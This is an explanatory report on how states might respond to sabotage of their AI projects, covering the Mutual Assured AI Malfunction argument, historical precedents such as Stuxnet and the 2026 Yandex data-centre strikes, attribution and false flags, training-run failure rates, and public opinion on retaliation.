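# How States Respond When Their AI Projects Are Attacked

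## What an attack on an AI project is, and the replies open to the state

Several governments now treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military and economic power, and some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's attempts to build it. A state attacked in this way can accept the loss, retaliate against the same kind of target or a different kind, rebuild in secret, or expel inspectors. No great power has yet publicly faced this choice over a leading AI project, so the evidence comes mostly from attacks on nuclear programmes, especially Iran's, and from strikes on data centres during the wars of 2026.

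### The parts of an AI project and the ways to damage one

An AI project is a state-run or state-backed effort to build advanced AI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reduces the technical inputs to compute, data and algorithms. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful mental work.) Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. A project also needs energy, capital and a fairly small number of very good researchers. It produces model weights, a set of numbers that, unlike a reactor, can be in several places at once. A strike that destroys a data centre may therefore leave the model intact on a disk elsewhere, while depriving its owner of the capacity to train the next one.

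The term "state-backed" fits the United States only loosely, because private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run the leading projects there. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, still treats the country as a single decision-maker, reasoning that the US government would become more involved once a rival started attacking. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field.) Greater government involvement is likely after a missile strike, but less certain after a cyberattack that a company notices first and would rather keep quiet about.

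Sabotage is deliberate damage to a project by cyberattack, tampering or physical force, whether or not the attacker admits it. In the least obvious cases, a training run, the long computation that produces a model, gives a disappointing result, or chips fail more often than they should. More serious attacks delete code or take a data centre offline, and the most extreme burn down a building. People can be targets too, from researchers to investors, according to Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Mueller thinks what follows an attack depends most on how extreme it is and how easily the victim can tell who did it. The two tend to increase together. He considers it safe to assume that no state could bomb American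 AI facilities anonymously, while attacks small enough to deny may also achieve less.

It is not always clear what counts as an attack on an AI project. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) includes disrupted supply chains, and propaganda that feeds local anger at data centres and at the power and water works that serve them. A government would probably not recognise such propaganda as an attack, let alone retaliate for it. Theft is different again, because copying a model's weights leaves the original working.

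### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from what rivals would fear if one state raced to build superintelligence alone. If that state succeeded and kept control of the system, it might gain weapons that let it dominate everyone else and perhaps even cancel their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control, everyone else would be in danger anyway. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they would disable the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues think they could, because large AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect. A government that understands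 this expects to lose any project that looks like a bid for dominance, so it holds back. The name for this standoff, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of attacks that starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes on the same targets. The last rung consists of attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They doubt that physical strikes will be necessary. They want rivals to discuss the ladder in advance so that nobody misreads a limited act of sabotage as the start of a war, and they want data centres built far from cities.

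MAIM combines a description with a recommendation, and a reader can accept either without the other. The description is that great powers already live under the threat of attacks on their AI projects, and the recommendation is that they use inspections and agreed limits to make the situation more stable.

For anyone trying to predict a reply, though, the echo of MAD misleads. Under MAD the reply is the deterrent: a state holds its fire because of what the victim would do afterwards. Under MAIM the sabotage comes first, and the feared penalty is the loss of the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say so in as many words when they answer their critics: "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation." Nor, they add, does it depend on attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, since a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it.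 The precedent they choose is America's effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. (Critics, Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, among them, doubt that a threat built this way can be as stable as MAD.)

All of this explains why a state might attack, but very little of it concerns how the attacked state might respond. Hendrycks and Khoja do consider a rival that is undeterred by early sabotage and hardens its project. They conclude that other states could then justifiably consider stronger measures, which covers the attacker's next move but not the victim's.

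Delaney restates MAIM as three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur: China expects superintelligence in American hands to leave it nearly powerless; China therefore attacks; and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives the last claim a probability of about 60 per cent, assuming the first two hold. In its favour, he expects American voters to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning dominance through AI, and thinks China might offer to slow its own work in exchange. Against it, American leaders may see backing down as weakness, or may not believe that China will go further. The estimate is one analyst's considered guess and nobody can check it, but it leaves a 40 per cent chance that the attacked state does not back down, which is a serious weakness in a strategy for keeping the peace.

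*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field published in July, calls the lack of a clear American posture on theft or sabotage of AI systems a significant gap. It proposes a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning, with sanctions and diplomatic penalties as example responses. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published a month later by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That exercise would be more useful if it continued for a few turns after the intervention to simulate China's response.

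### What the attacked state can do

Retaliation is harm that a state does in answer to an attack. It can serve three aims, which governments tend not to separate in public: punishment, deterrence, and restoring the state's standing. Punishment makes the attacker suffer for the harm it did. Deterrence is meant to prevent future attacks. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive. This works only if the attacker connects the retaliation with its attack and expects more if it attacks again. Restoring standing is aimed at the public at home, allies, and other rivals who might be drawing conclusions from the state's response.

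The three aims favour different replies. A cyberattack that nobody hears about can punish, but it doesn't restore standing. A missile attack with advance warning can restore standing while destroying almost nothing, and Iran's strike on the American air base at Al Udeid in Qatar in June 2025 seems to be an example. Deterrence is the hardest of the three to achieve. Mueller argues that damaging the attacker's AI sector in return would probably not be enough, because a state that is losing the race may be quite willing to sacrifice its own weaker project to damage the leader's. To deter such a state, the victim has to threaten something the attacker values more, but the attacker may then doubt that the victim would carry out the threat.

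A state's reply can escalate a conflict vertically, horizontally or both. Vertical escalation means using greater force or a more destructive weapon, as when a state answers a cyberattack on a data centre with a missile. Horizontal escalation means targeting places, sectors or countries not already involved, such as the attacker's shipping or a base on an ally's soil. A reply in kind, against the same sort of target as the one attacked, need not escalate in either way.

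The table compares the main replies. Its entries are rough judgements rather than measurements. Speed means the time from the original attack until the reply takes effect.

| Reply | What it costs the attacked state | How fast it works | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb the loss | The lost work, and perhaps a reputation as a safe target | At once | Low, if the attack stayed secret too |
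| Reply in kind against the attacker's AI project | Modest for a cyberattack, high for a physical strike; exposes whatever compute it has left to another round | Days for missiles; months for a cyberattack without existing access | From almost none to total |
| Cyberattack on other targets, or attack through a proxy (an outside group acting for the state) | Little at first; later, blame for things it did not order | Days if access or a willing group exists, otherwise months | Deniable for a while |
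| Open military force | Risk of war, and losses in the next exchange | Hours to weeks: Iran answered Israel the same day in June 2025, Israel answered Iran after 25 days in October 2024 | Total |
| Strikes on undefended targets in other regions or sectors | New enemies, including states that had stayed out | Days to weeks | High |
| Rebuild faster, dispersed or in secret | Very high in money and efficiency; less time for safety testing | Months to years | Low by design, though large sites are hard to hide |
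| Shut out inspectors | Little money; more suspicion, possibly sanctions or a second attack | Days to weeks | The act is public, and what follows is hidden |

States combine these replies. After it was bombed in June 2025, Iran fired missiles and, within weeks, suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The last row fits AI less well than the others for now, because no international inspectorate for AI exists. An attacked state could still cut off outside evaluators or walk away from talks on creating an inspectorate.

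### The cases, and how close they come

- 7 June 1981: Israeli aircraft destroy Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad.
- June 2010: Security researchers discover Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant.
- April 2024: Israel kills Iranian commanders in Damascus; Iran fires missiles and drones at Israel; Israel strikes near Isfahan.
- October 2024: Iran fires ballistic missiles at Israel; Israel strikes military sites in Iran.
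- June 2025: Israel and then the United States bomb Iran's nuclear sites; Iran fires missiles at Israel and Al Udeid.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel attack Iran, opening a war in which strikes also hit data centres in the Gulf.
- 2026: Russian strikes hit data centres in Ukraine.
- 8 to 11 October 2026: Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company.

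None of these cases is an attack on a leading AI project. Osirak and the 2025 bombing come closest in motive. In both, as in MAIM, the attacker wanted to stop a rival from acquiring something that would change the balance of power. But Iraq and Iran were weaker than the states that bombed them and had no nuclear weapons, so any restraint they showed may be a poor guide to how the United States or China would behave. Stuxnet resembles the covert rung of the ladder. The exchanges of 2024 did not begin with an attack on a strategic technology, but they do show how a government times and sizes a reply when it wants people to see it.

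The October strikes on Yandex hit the kind of target that an attack on an AI project would. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, counts three of the company's six Russian data centres hit in under a week, with two shut down completely. The first, at Sasovo in the Ryazan region, reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. It stopped work completely, though nobody was hurt, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Euronews emphasised the damage to Russian AI in its headline, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Ordinary Russians experienced the strikes as a disruption to services. Antoniuk describes trouble with payments, deliveries and cloud services, and Benson (2026),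 in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes major disruption to daily life. An attacker who wants to hit only the training of AI models may find that a country's shops and taxis depend on the same buildings, and the victim's public will judge the attack by the disruption to those services.

The Yandex case is seriously limited as a guide to retaliation, however, because Russia and Ukraine had already been at full-scale war for more than four years. The first strike followed a wave of Russian attacks (The Moscow Times, *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks*, 2026), and Russia would have kept bombing Ukraine even if no data centre had been hit. It is therefore nearly impossible to tell which later Russian strike, if any, was retaliation for Sasovo. Russia is also a nuclear power, and it did not treat the loss of AI supercomputers as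 a reason to use nuclear weapons. That is mildly reassuring, but Russia is not a leader in AI (Hendrycks and Khoja name it as a country with a weak domestic programme), so it had less to lose than the United States or China would.

A peacetime case would be far more informative, but as of early December 2026 none appears to be publicly known. No state has admitted to sabotaging a leading AI project outside a war, and no government or company has publicly accused one of doing so. The publicly known peacetime incidents involve copying and spying. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that Chinese companies were extracting the abilities of leading American models through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). In December, the press reported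 that hackers with ties to China had broken into sensitive CIA and FBI networks, and that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below the third of five levels on a widely used security scale from RAND. Reuters could not verify either report, and China has historically denied such accusations (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post).

If the second report is right, states can already get inside leading AI companies, and an intruder who can copy a model may also be able to damage one. The lack of known cases is more reassuring for some kinds of attack than for others. The bombing of a data centre would be reported almost immediately, but a company might not recognise that a training run had been sabotaged, because, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. A rival may already have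 ruined a project's training run and left the project blaming its own engineers.

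## Establishing whether it was sabotage and who did it

Unless an attack is obvious, as with a missile strike on a data centre, a government has to find out whether it was attacked and then by whom, and it may have to choose a response before it knows either. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that while the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, the Iranians blamed the broken machines on faulty parts, their own incompetence or a domestic saboteur.

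### How Stuxnet passed for bad engineering

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The model at Natanz, the IR-1, broke often even without an attack. Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Albright and his colleagues inferred that the machines had broken, and thought this was more than they would expect even from the IR-1. The plant had about 9,000 centrifuges at the time, according to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict. A follow-up study reported by Iran Times estimated that about 1,000 were also lost to routine operation. On those figures, Stuxnet broke roughly as many centrifuges as routine operation did. The damage slowed the plant's expansion but did not stop enrichment.

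The worm's makers seem to have wanted the damage to look ordinary. An earlier version was apparently active by late 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains that this version could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough of them to make the operators suspicious. It also took over the monitoring system to hide what was happening from them. The better-known version, which changed the speed at which the centrifuges spun, came later and was cruder. Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) points out that researchers discovered it fairly quickly. The sabotage had apparently gone undiscovered for about two and a half years, from late 2007 to June 2010. If the attackers had kept using the stealthier version, Iran might have gone on buying better parts for much longer.

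European security researchers, not Iran, found the worm, because it had spread to computers all over the world. Its makers had set it to cause damage only in conditions that matched Natanz, so it did nothing on those computers. Identifying the target took time even after researchers had the code. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, spent three years on the analysis he published as *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). He recalls that for months nobody wanted to believe the target was Iran's nuclear programme.

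Naming the attacker was harder still. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how several companies divided up the technical work, with some studying how the Stuxnet worm spread and others what it did on arrival. Researchers then found that Duqu, a spying program, shared rare pieces of code with Stuxnet. They were reasonably certain that the same people had written both, but they still didn't know who those people were. Stuxnet is usually attributed to the United States and Israel, but seven years after its discovery, *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) still qualified that attribution with "presumably". The Iranian government admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

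### How often large training runs fail by themselves

Training runs break down far more often than most people outside the industry would guess. The usual illustration is Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, a large language model. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts its figures: 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one every three hours, with hardware to blame for 78 per cent of them. Newer numbers are worse, mainly because the runs are bigger. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, most of them Meta engineers, list 678 interruptions in a job on about 32,000 chips. At 100,000 chips they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Since a conventional restart at that size takes about 10 minutes, such a run would spend more than half its time not training, with no enemy anywhere near it. (Their own redesign raises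 the useful share from 44 to 80 per cent.)

Only seven of Meta's 678 interruptions are listed as having an unknown cause. Anyone looking for sabotage would have the most trouble with the 37 in which the computation produced wrong numbers. Some of these came from silent data corruption, where a faulty chip returns a wrong answer and reports no error. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days, and in one case the visible damage was confined to 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters. Silent corruption also affects Google, which has estimated that it occurs every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

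Engineers can often learn little about the cause of a failure from its symptoms. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one month's large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, produced 62 memory errors of a single type, of which 41 came from mistakes in users' code and 21 from the underlying machines and software. The paper also counts 5,948 failures in three months that came with no clear error signal, such as jobs that hung. ByteDance's system often removes a whole group of suspect machines and restarts without trying to find the exact cause, because leaving thousands of chips idle during an investigation costs too much. This is sensible engineering but a poor way to catch a saboteur, because a machine that somebody had tampered with could be removed along with the merely broken ones, and nobody would have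 a reason to investigate it.

The normal failure rate also changes, which makes an abnormal rate harder to recognise. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day on a little over 1,600 chips of a newly introduced type. Per chip, that is about seven times the Llama 3 rate, though the two counts may use different definitions of a disruption. A state that has just moved its AI project to unfamiliar chips, perhaps because a rival cut off its old supply, will find sabotage hardest to recognise in the months when it most expects it.

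### What one suspicious clue is worth

Suppose that 2 per cent of a project's unexplained failures are sabotage. Investigators find a pattern in the latest failure that appears in 60 per cent of sabotage cases and 5 per cent of ordinary faults. The pattern raises the probability of sabotage to about 20 per cent, so an ordinary fault is still the more likely explanation.

Suppose that out of 1,000 unexplained failures, 20 are sabotage and 980 are faults, and that a particular pattern appears in 12 of the 20 and 49 of the 980. Of the 61 failures that show the pattern, 12 are sabotage, so the chance that any one of them is sabotage is about 20 per cent. Suppose also that if it was sabotage, the chief suspect is 70 per cent likely to be the saboteur. The chance that the suspect did it is then 70 per cent of 20 per cent, or about 14 per cent. There is about a 6 per cent chance that someone else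 did it and an 80 per cent chance that nobody did.

All these numbers are invented, and the first matters most. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, and for a second, independent clue that is just as strong.

| Share of unexplained failures that are sabotage | Sabotage, after one clue | Chief suspect did it, after one clue | Sabotage, after two clues | Chief suspect did it, after two clues |
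|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 2% | 22% | 16% |
| 2% | 20% | 14% | 75% | 52% |
| 10% | 57% | 40% | 94% | 66% |

Nobody has published a real figure for the first column, and an official who believes war is coming may move from the middle row to the bottom one without any new evidence from the data centre. Two intelligence services could therefore read the same log and disagree in good faith about whether there was an attack. Two clues count as separate evidence only if they are independent. If one bad batch of chips would explain both, the second adds little.

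In this example, however thoroughly engineers examine the machines, the probability that the chief suspect was responsible cannot exceed 70 per cent, because further evidence of sabotage does not show who did it.

### Putting a name to the attacker

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The work happens at several levels at once. Technical analysts ask how the intruder got in, others reconstruct the whole operation and work out what sort of organisation could have run it, and senior officials ask who was responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall at the higher levels, because a log file may show exactly how someone entered a network without showing the motive.

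Intelligence from outside the network can help identify an attacker when the digital traces are not enough. In 1998 American investigators discovered that spies had been copying files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. The digital traces did not settle who was behind the campaign, which the investigators called Moonlight Maze. They added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. They eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable confidence. Few companies could do this, so an AI developer that suspects a foreign state will probably have to go to its own government.

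An investigation can also identify the right person and still blame the wrong state. Edwards and colleagues observe that an attack traced to a military base may still have been unauthorised. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out a cyberattack and conclude too quickly that Iran directed them. American officials who caught a Chinese-born engineer tampering with a training run could blame China just as hastily. Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that naming the party ultimately responsible involves law and politics as well as facts. A government under pressure may decide the political question before the legal and factual ones.

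Governments have come close to acting against the wrong culprit. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, the Pentagon found intruders in its networks who appeared to be operating from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Investigators had suspected Iraq because Washington was already focused on it, not because the teenagers had tried to implicate it.

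### False flags

Some attackers create that confusion on purpose. A cyberattack now known as Olympic Destroyer struck the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency carried it out and used North Korean internet addresses to make North Korea look responsible. In 2019 the American and British cyber agencies revealed that Turla, a Russian hacking group, had broken into organisations in the Middle East with Iranian tools and infrastructure, so that a victim who traced the intrusion would be led to Iran.

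Investigators detected both false flags, but a successful one would appear in the record as someone else's attack, so there is no way to count how many have succeeded.

An attacker that impersonates another country does best to choose one the victim already suspects. Baliga and colleagues show formally that, other things being equal, an impostor prefers to imitate a state that is aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Evidence that points neatly at the chief suspect therefore deserves some extra doubt, but a guilty suspect can exploit that doubt by claiming it was framed. The incentive to impersonate may be stronger in an AI race than in their model, where no attacker gains or loses when the victim punishes another. In a race, the country in third place would gain a good deal if the leader retaliated against the country in second.

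### When better detection makes attacks more likely

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* is mainly a mathematical model of this problem. It has one defender, several possible attackers and a single round, in which at most one attacker gets the chance to strike. The defender then sees a signal, or sees nothing, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It can make three mistakes: missing an attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet; blaming the wrong party; or seeing an attack where there was none. (In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database to the FBI. The hackers were testers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.)

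The defender gets a benefit of *y* from punishing the guilty and *y* − 1 from punishing the innocent, so it punishes a suspect only if the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. An attacker weighs its gain from attacking against the added risk of punishment. Attackers therefore affect one another even when they are unconnected. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less, so the others can attack more safely.

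In the paper's main example, the defender is Iran and the possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia. Each attacker gets an opportunity to strike one time in three, and the remaining third of the time neither does. Iran needs to be more than 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of all attacks. When it does detect something, it sees one of two signals. One points to Israel and is right 76 per cent of the time, and the other appears only after a Saudi attack. Iran retaliates after either signal, which restrains both attackers somewhat. Israel uses four-fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia uses half.

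Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly caught ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust the Saudi signal, so it stops retaliating when it sees that signal. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the Israeli signal becomes unreliable too. That signal is now right only two times in three, which is below Iran's threshold for retaliating. Iran therefore stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

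Trying to be more certain can backfire in a similar way. In a second example, the United States learns to recognise code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. When an apparent attack lacks the code, American officials are more inclined to think it is a false alarm and retaliate less often, so North Korea's rate of attack rises from a quarter to a third.

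Fewer false alarms, by contrast, always strengthen deterrence in the model. An AI project may therefore gain more from better diagnosis of ordinary faults than from a more sensitive alarm. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in test jobs, and their diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of them. Such a tool can't show whether someone caused a fault on purpose, but it would leave far fewer unexplained failures that a nervous government might mistake for sabotage.

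The model leaves out some of what matters most here. It assumes that the defender benefits from punishing a known culprit, that attackers know how good the defender's detection is, and that nothing happens after the defender responds. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, while a milder one can weaken it because the defender may be tempted to use it instead of the harsher one. But no punished state in it retaliates, so this result is a weak argument for answering a cyberattack with missiles.

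### When it pays to blame anyone

A state that knows who attacked it may still prefer to keep quiet. Edwards and colleagues model this as a "blame game" between one attacker and one victim. The attacker is either vulnerable to blame, meaning that the victim can hurt it by counterattack or exposure, or not vulnerable. A victim who blames a vulnerable attacker gains *g*. One who blames an invulnerable attacker looks weak and pays *C*, and one who does nothing pays *n*, mostly in public anger. If the victim is unsure which kind of attacker it faces, blaming pays when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

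(*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

If *g* is 2, *C* is 4 and *n* is 1, the victim should blame the attacker when it thinks the attacker is more than 50 per cent likely to be vulnerable. If public anger raises *n* to 3, the threshold drops to 17 per cent, even though the victim has learned nothing new about the attack.

Edwards and colleagues use the model to explain why some states stayed quiet after being attacked. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, Syria surely knew who had done it, but accusing Israel and then doing nothing would have been humiliating, so it did not immediately acknowledge the attack. The same reasoning would explain why Iran was slow to blame anyone publicly for Stuxnet, if Iran thought the attackers were out of its reach. By contrast, as public pressure grew in 2016, the United States blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee,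 even though President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

An accident or a third party can also set two peaceful states against each other in this model, if the victim believes its rival is responsible and the rival answers the accusation with an attack. Edwards and colleagues fold such later rounds into the cost of blaming, which keeps the mathematics simple but obscures the escalation a government would worry about most. They also exclude the case in which the victim knowingly blames an innocent state. Rid and Buchanan distrust this style of work, and in a footnote they single out an earlier model of cyber conflict for "faux-precision". Robert Axelrod co-wrote both that model and the blame game. The complaint has some force, since nobody can measure *C* or *n*. The formula is still useful for showing that a victim's silence is poor evidence that it doesn't know who attacked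 it, and that an accusation may reflect public anger more than proof.

### Acting early or waiting

Waiting usually improves the evidence. According to Rid and Buchanan, the quality of attribution depends on the time available, the investigators' skill and resources, and how careful the attacker was. They warn that in a serious crisis, political events may outpace the investigation. Langner's three years would be too long to wait in an AI race. By then the attacker could have finished its own model, and a punishment that arrives years late may not look like a response to the attack. Early retaliation might also stop an attack still under way. But in the example above, a government that retaliates on the first clue has a 14 per cent chance of hitting the right target.

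Commitments made in advance can make the choice a little easier. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a short piece for policymakers by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, advises the United States to retaliate hard when an attack's origin is clear and to hold back when it is not. The advice is sound, but it gives a careful attacker a reason to keep an attack's origin unclear.

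A state can act against the operation before it knows who is responsible, and leave any action against the culprit until later. It can restart training from an older saved copy, replace suspect machines and keep them for study, check its staff, and publish what it has found. Rid and Buchanan describe several spying campaigns that shut down after a security company exposed them, one within an hour. Two of the published reports did not name even a suspected country. The effect doesn't always last. A Chinese military hacking unit went quiet for 41 days after its exposure in 2013 and was back to normal within about 160 days. Even a pause of that length gives investigators useful time, but publication also shows the attacker what the victim can detect.

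Outsiders trying to predict a government's response can learn from how quickly it accuses someone. Engineers can need days to explain a single corrupted calculation even when nobody is trying to deceive them. A government that names a foreign culprit within days of a failed training run therefore probably has evidence from spies or intercepted communications, or had already made up its mind.

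## How public opinion and regime legitimacy press on the decision

Public anger over an attack depends a good deal on what citizens learn about it and on what their leaders promised beforehand. Edwards and colleagues take that anger as given in their model of the blame game.

### How domestic politics can force a reply or prevent one

The best-known mechanism is the audience cost, the support that leaders lose at home when they publicly threaten force and then back down. The political scientist James Fearon, who described it in 1994, argued that it makes threats believable, because a rival who sees that backing down would hurt the leader has more reason to expect the leader to follow through. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports that many experiments have found that citizens disapprove of leaders who back down. A government that has promised a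 crushing response to any attack on its AI project therefore has less freedom after an attack than one that promised nothing.

A second mechanism is the rally-round-the-flag effect, a temporary rise in support for a leader during an international crisis. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from about 51 per cent to about 90 per cent in the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, suggest that people rally behind a leader whom they expect to defend the group's honour, and may withdraw their support if the leader does nothing.

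Rivals within the elite can matter more than the public, especially where nobody votes. A general or party boss who wants the leader's job can call restraint cowardice. This is one reason two governments may both prefer to keep an attack deniable. Sukin and Hedgecock note in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026) that mutual deniability can help leaders avoid provoking hawks at home. Leaders who base their right to rule on protecting a national achievement are even more vulnerable, because an attack on that achievement is also evidence that they failed.

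Public opinion can also prevent retaliation. In the research on American wars that Dafoe and colleagues review, support for a military mission falls roughly with the logarithm of casualties. On that pattern, support drops about as much when deaths rise from 10 to 100 as when they rise from 100 to 1,000, so each early death reduces support more than a later one. A president considering retaliation has to weigh public anger over the attack against the public's likely reaction to the first Americans killed in the response.

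### What people say they want after an attack

An attack can make people more willing to fight rather than more cautious. Dafoe and colleagues tested this on an online sample of Americans, who read about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. In the control group, 40 per cent were willing to use military force to back up American claims, compared with 64 per cent of those who read about an attack on the American military. The group that read about the attack also accepted more economic loss, more military casualties and a higher risk of war.

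Another version tested whether an attack has this effect just by showing people that China is more aggressive than they thought. In it, the planes flew dangerously close and then collided more or less by chance, killing the American pilot. Respondents who read about the collision held about the same beliefs about Chinese intentions as those who read about a near miss, but they still preferred stronger escalation and tolerated somewhat higher economic costs. The pilot's death provoked people only when it happened in a confrontation with another country. In a further version he died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol, and his death had no effect on any of the four measures of resolve.

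Most people would see a ruined training run as an accident, like storm damage. The public would have no confrontation to be angry about until someone showed that an enemy caused the failure.

People often react less strongly to cyberattacks than to bombs. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel professionally made television news clips about terrorist attacks on railways. The clips varied in whether the terrorists used a cyberattack or conventional means, and in whether anybody died. When nobody died, support for retaliatory strikes was substantially lower after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack, but this difference disappeared when there were deaths.

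Anger, rather than fear or a sense of threat, linked the clips to support for strikes. Shandler and colleagues cite earlier work in which angry people supported punishing groups that merely resembled the culprit, so the public may be satisfied with retaliation against the wrong country.

An earlier experiment that they also cite gave 2,000 Americans different versions of a Russian cyberattack. Some versions drained bank accounts, while others caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants and killed hundreds or thousands of people. The deadly versions raised support for air strikes on Russia by about 32 percentage points but made no difference to support for sanctions or a similar cyberattack in return. The 32-point figure probably overstates the effect of deaths alone, because a meltdown differs from a bank theft in other ways too. Telling people that both American parties accepted Russia's guilt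 raised support for each of the three responses by about 6 points. Making the damage about ten times greater raised support for air strikes by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) report a survey experiment that found high support for retaliation regardless of an attack's scale. Covertness made the most difference. People supported retaliation less when it was unclear who was responsible or when the attack took a long time to come to light. Equally covert physical attacks also drew less support for retaliation.

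These results conflict less than they seem to. The Russian experiment also found that scale hardly mattered, so the important distinction may be between no deaths and some deaths. The results on certainty are harder to reconcile, because in the Russian experiment it made no appreciable difference whether officials thought Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, may explain this. Uncertainty generally lowered support for retaliation, but respondents were less willing to give the benefit of the doubt to a rival than to an ally. Doubts about the evidence may therefore do little to restrain the American public if the suspect is China.

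Many people will not have heard of the attack. In the SolarWinds hack, discovered in December 2020, intruders breached American government agencies through a software supplier. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported a poll in which only 48 per cent of Americans had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about it. A government that wants to avoid retaliating for a sabotaged training run will probably face little public pressure to do so.

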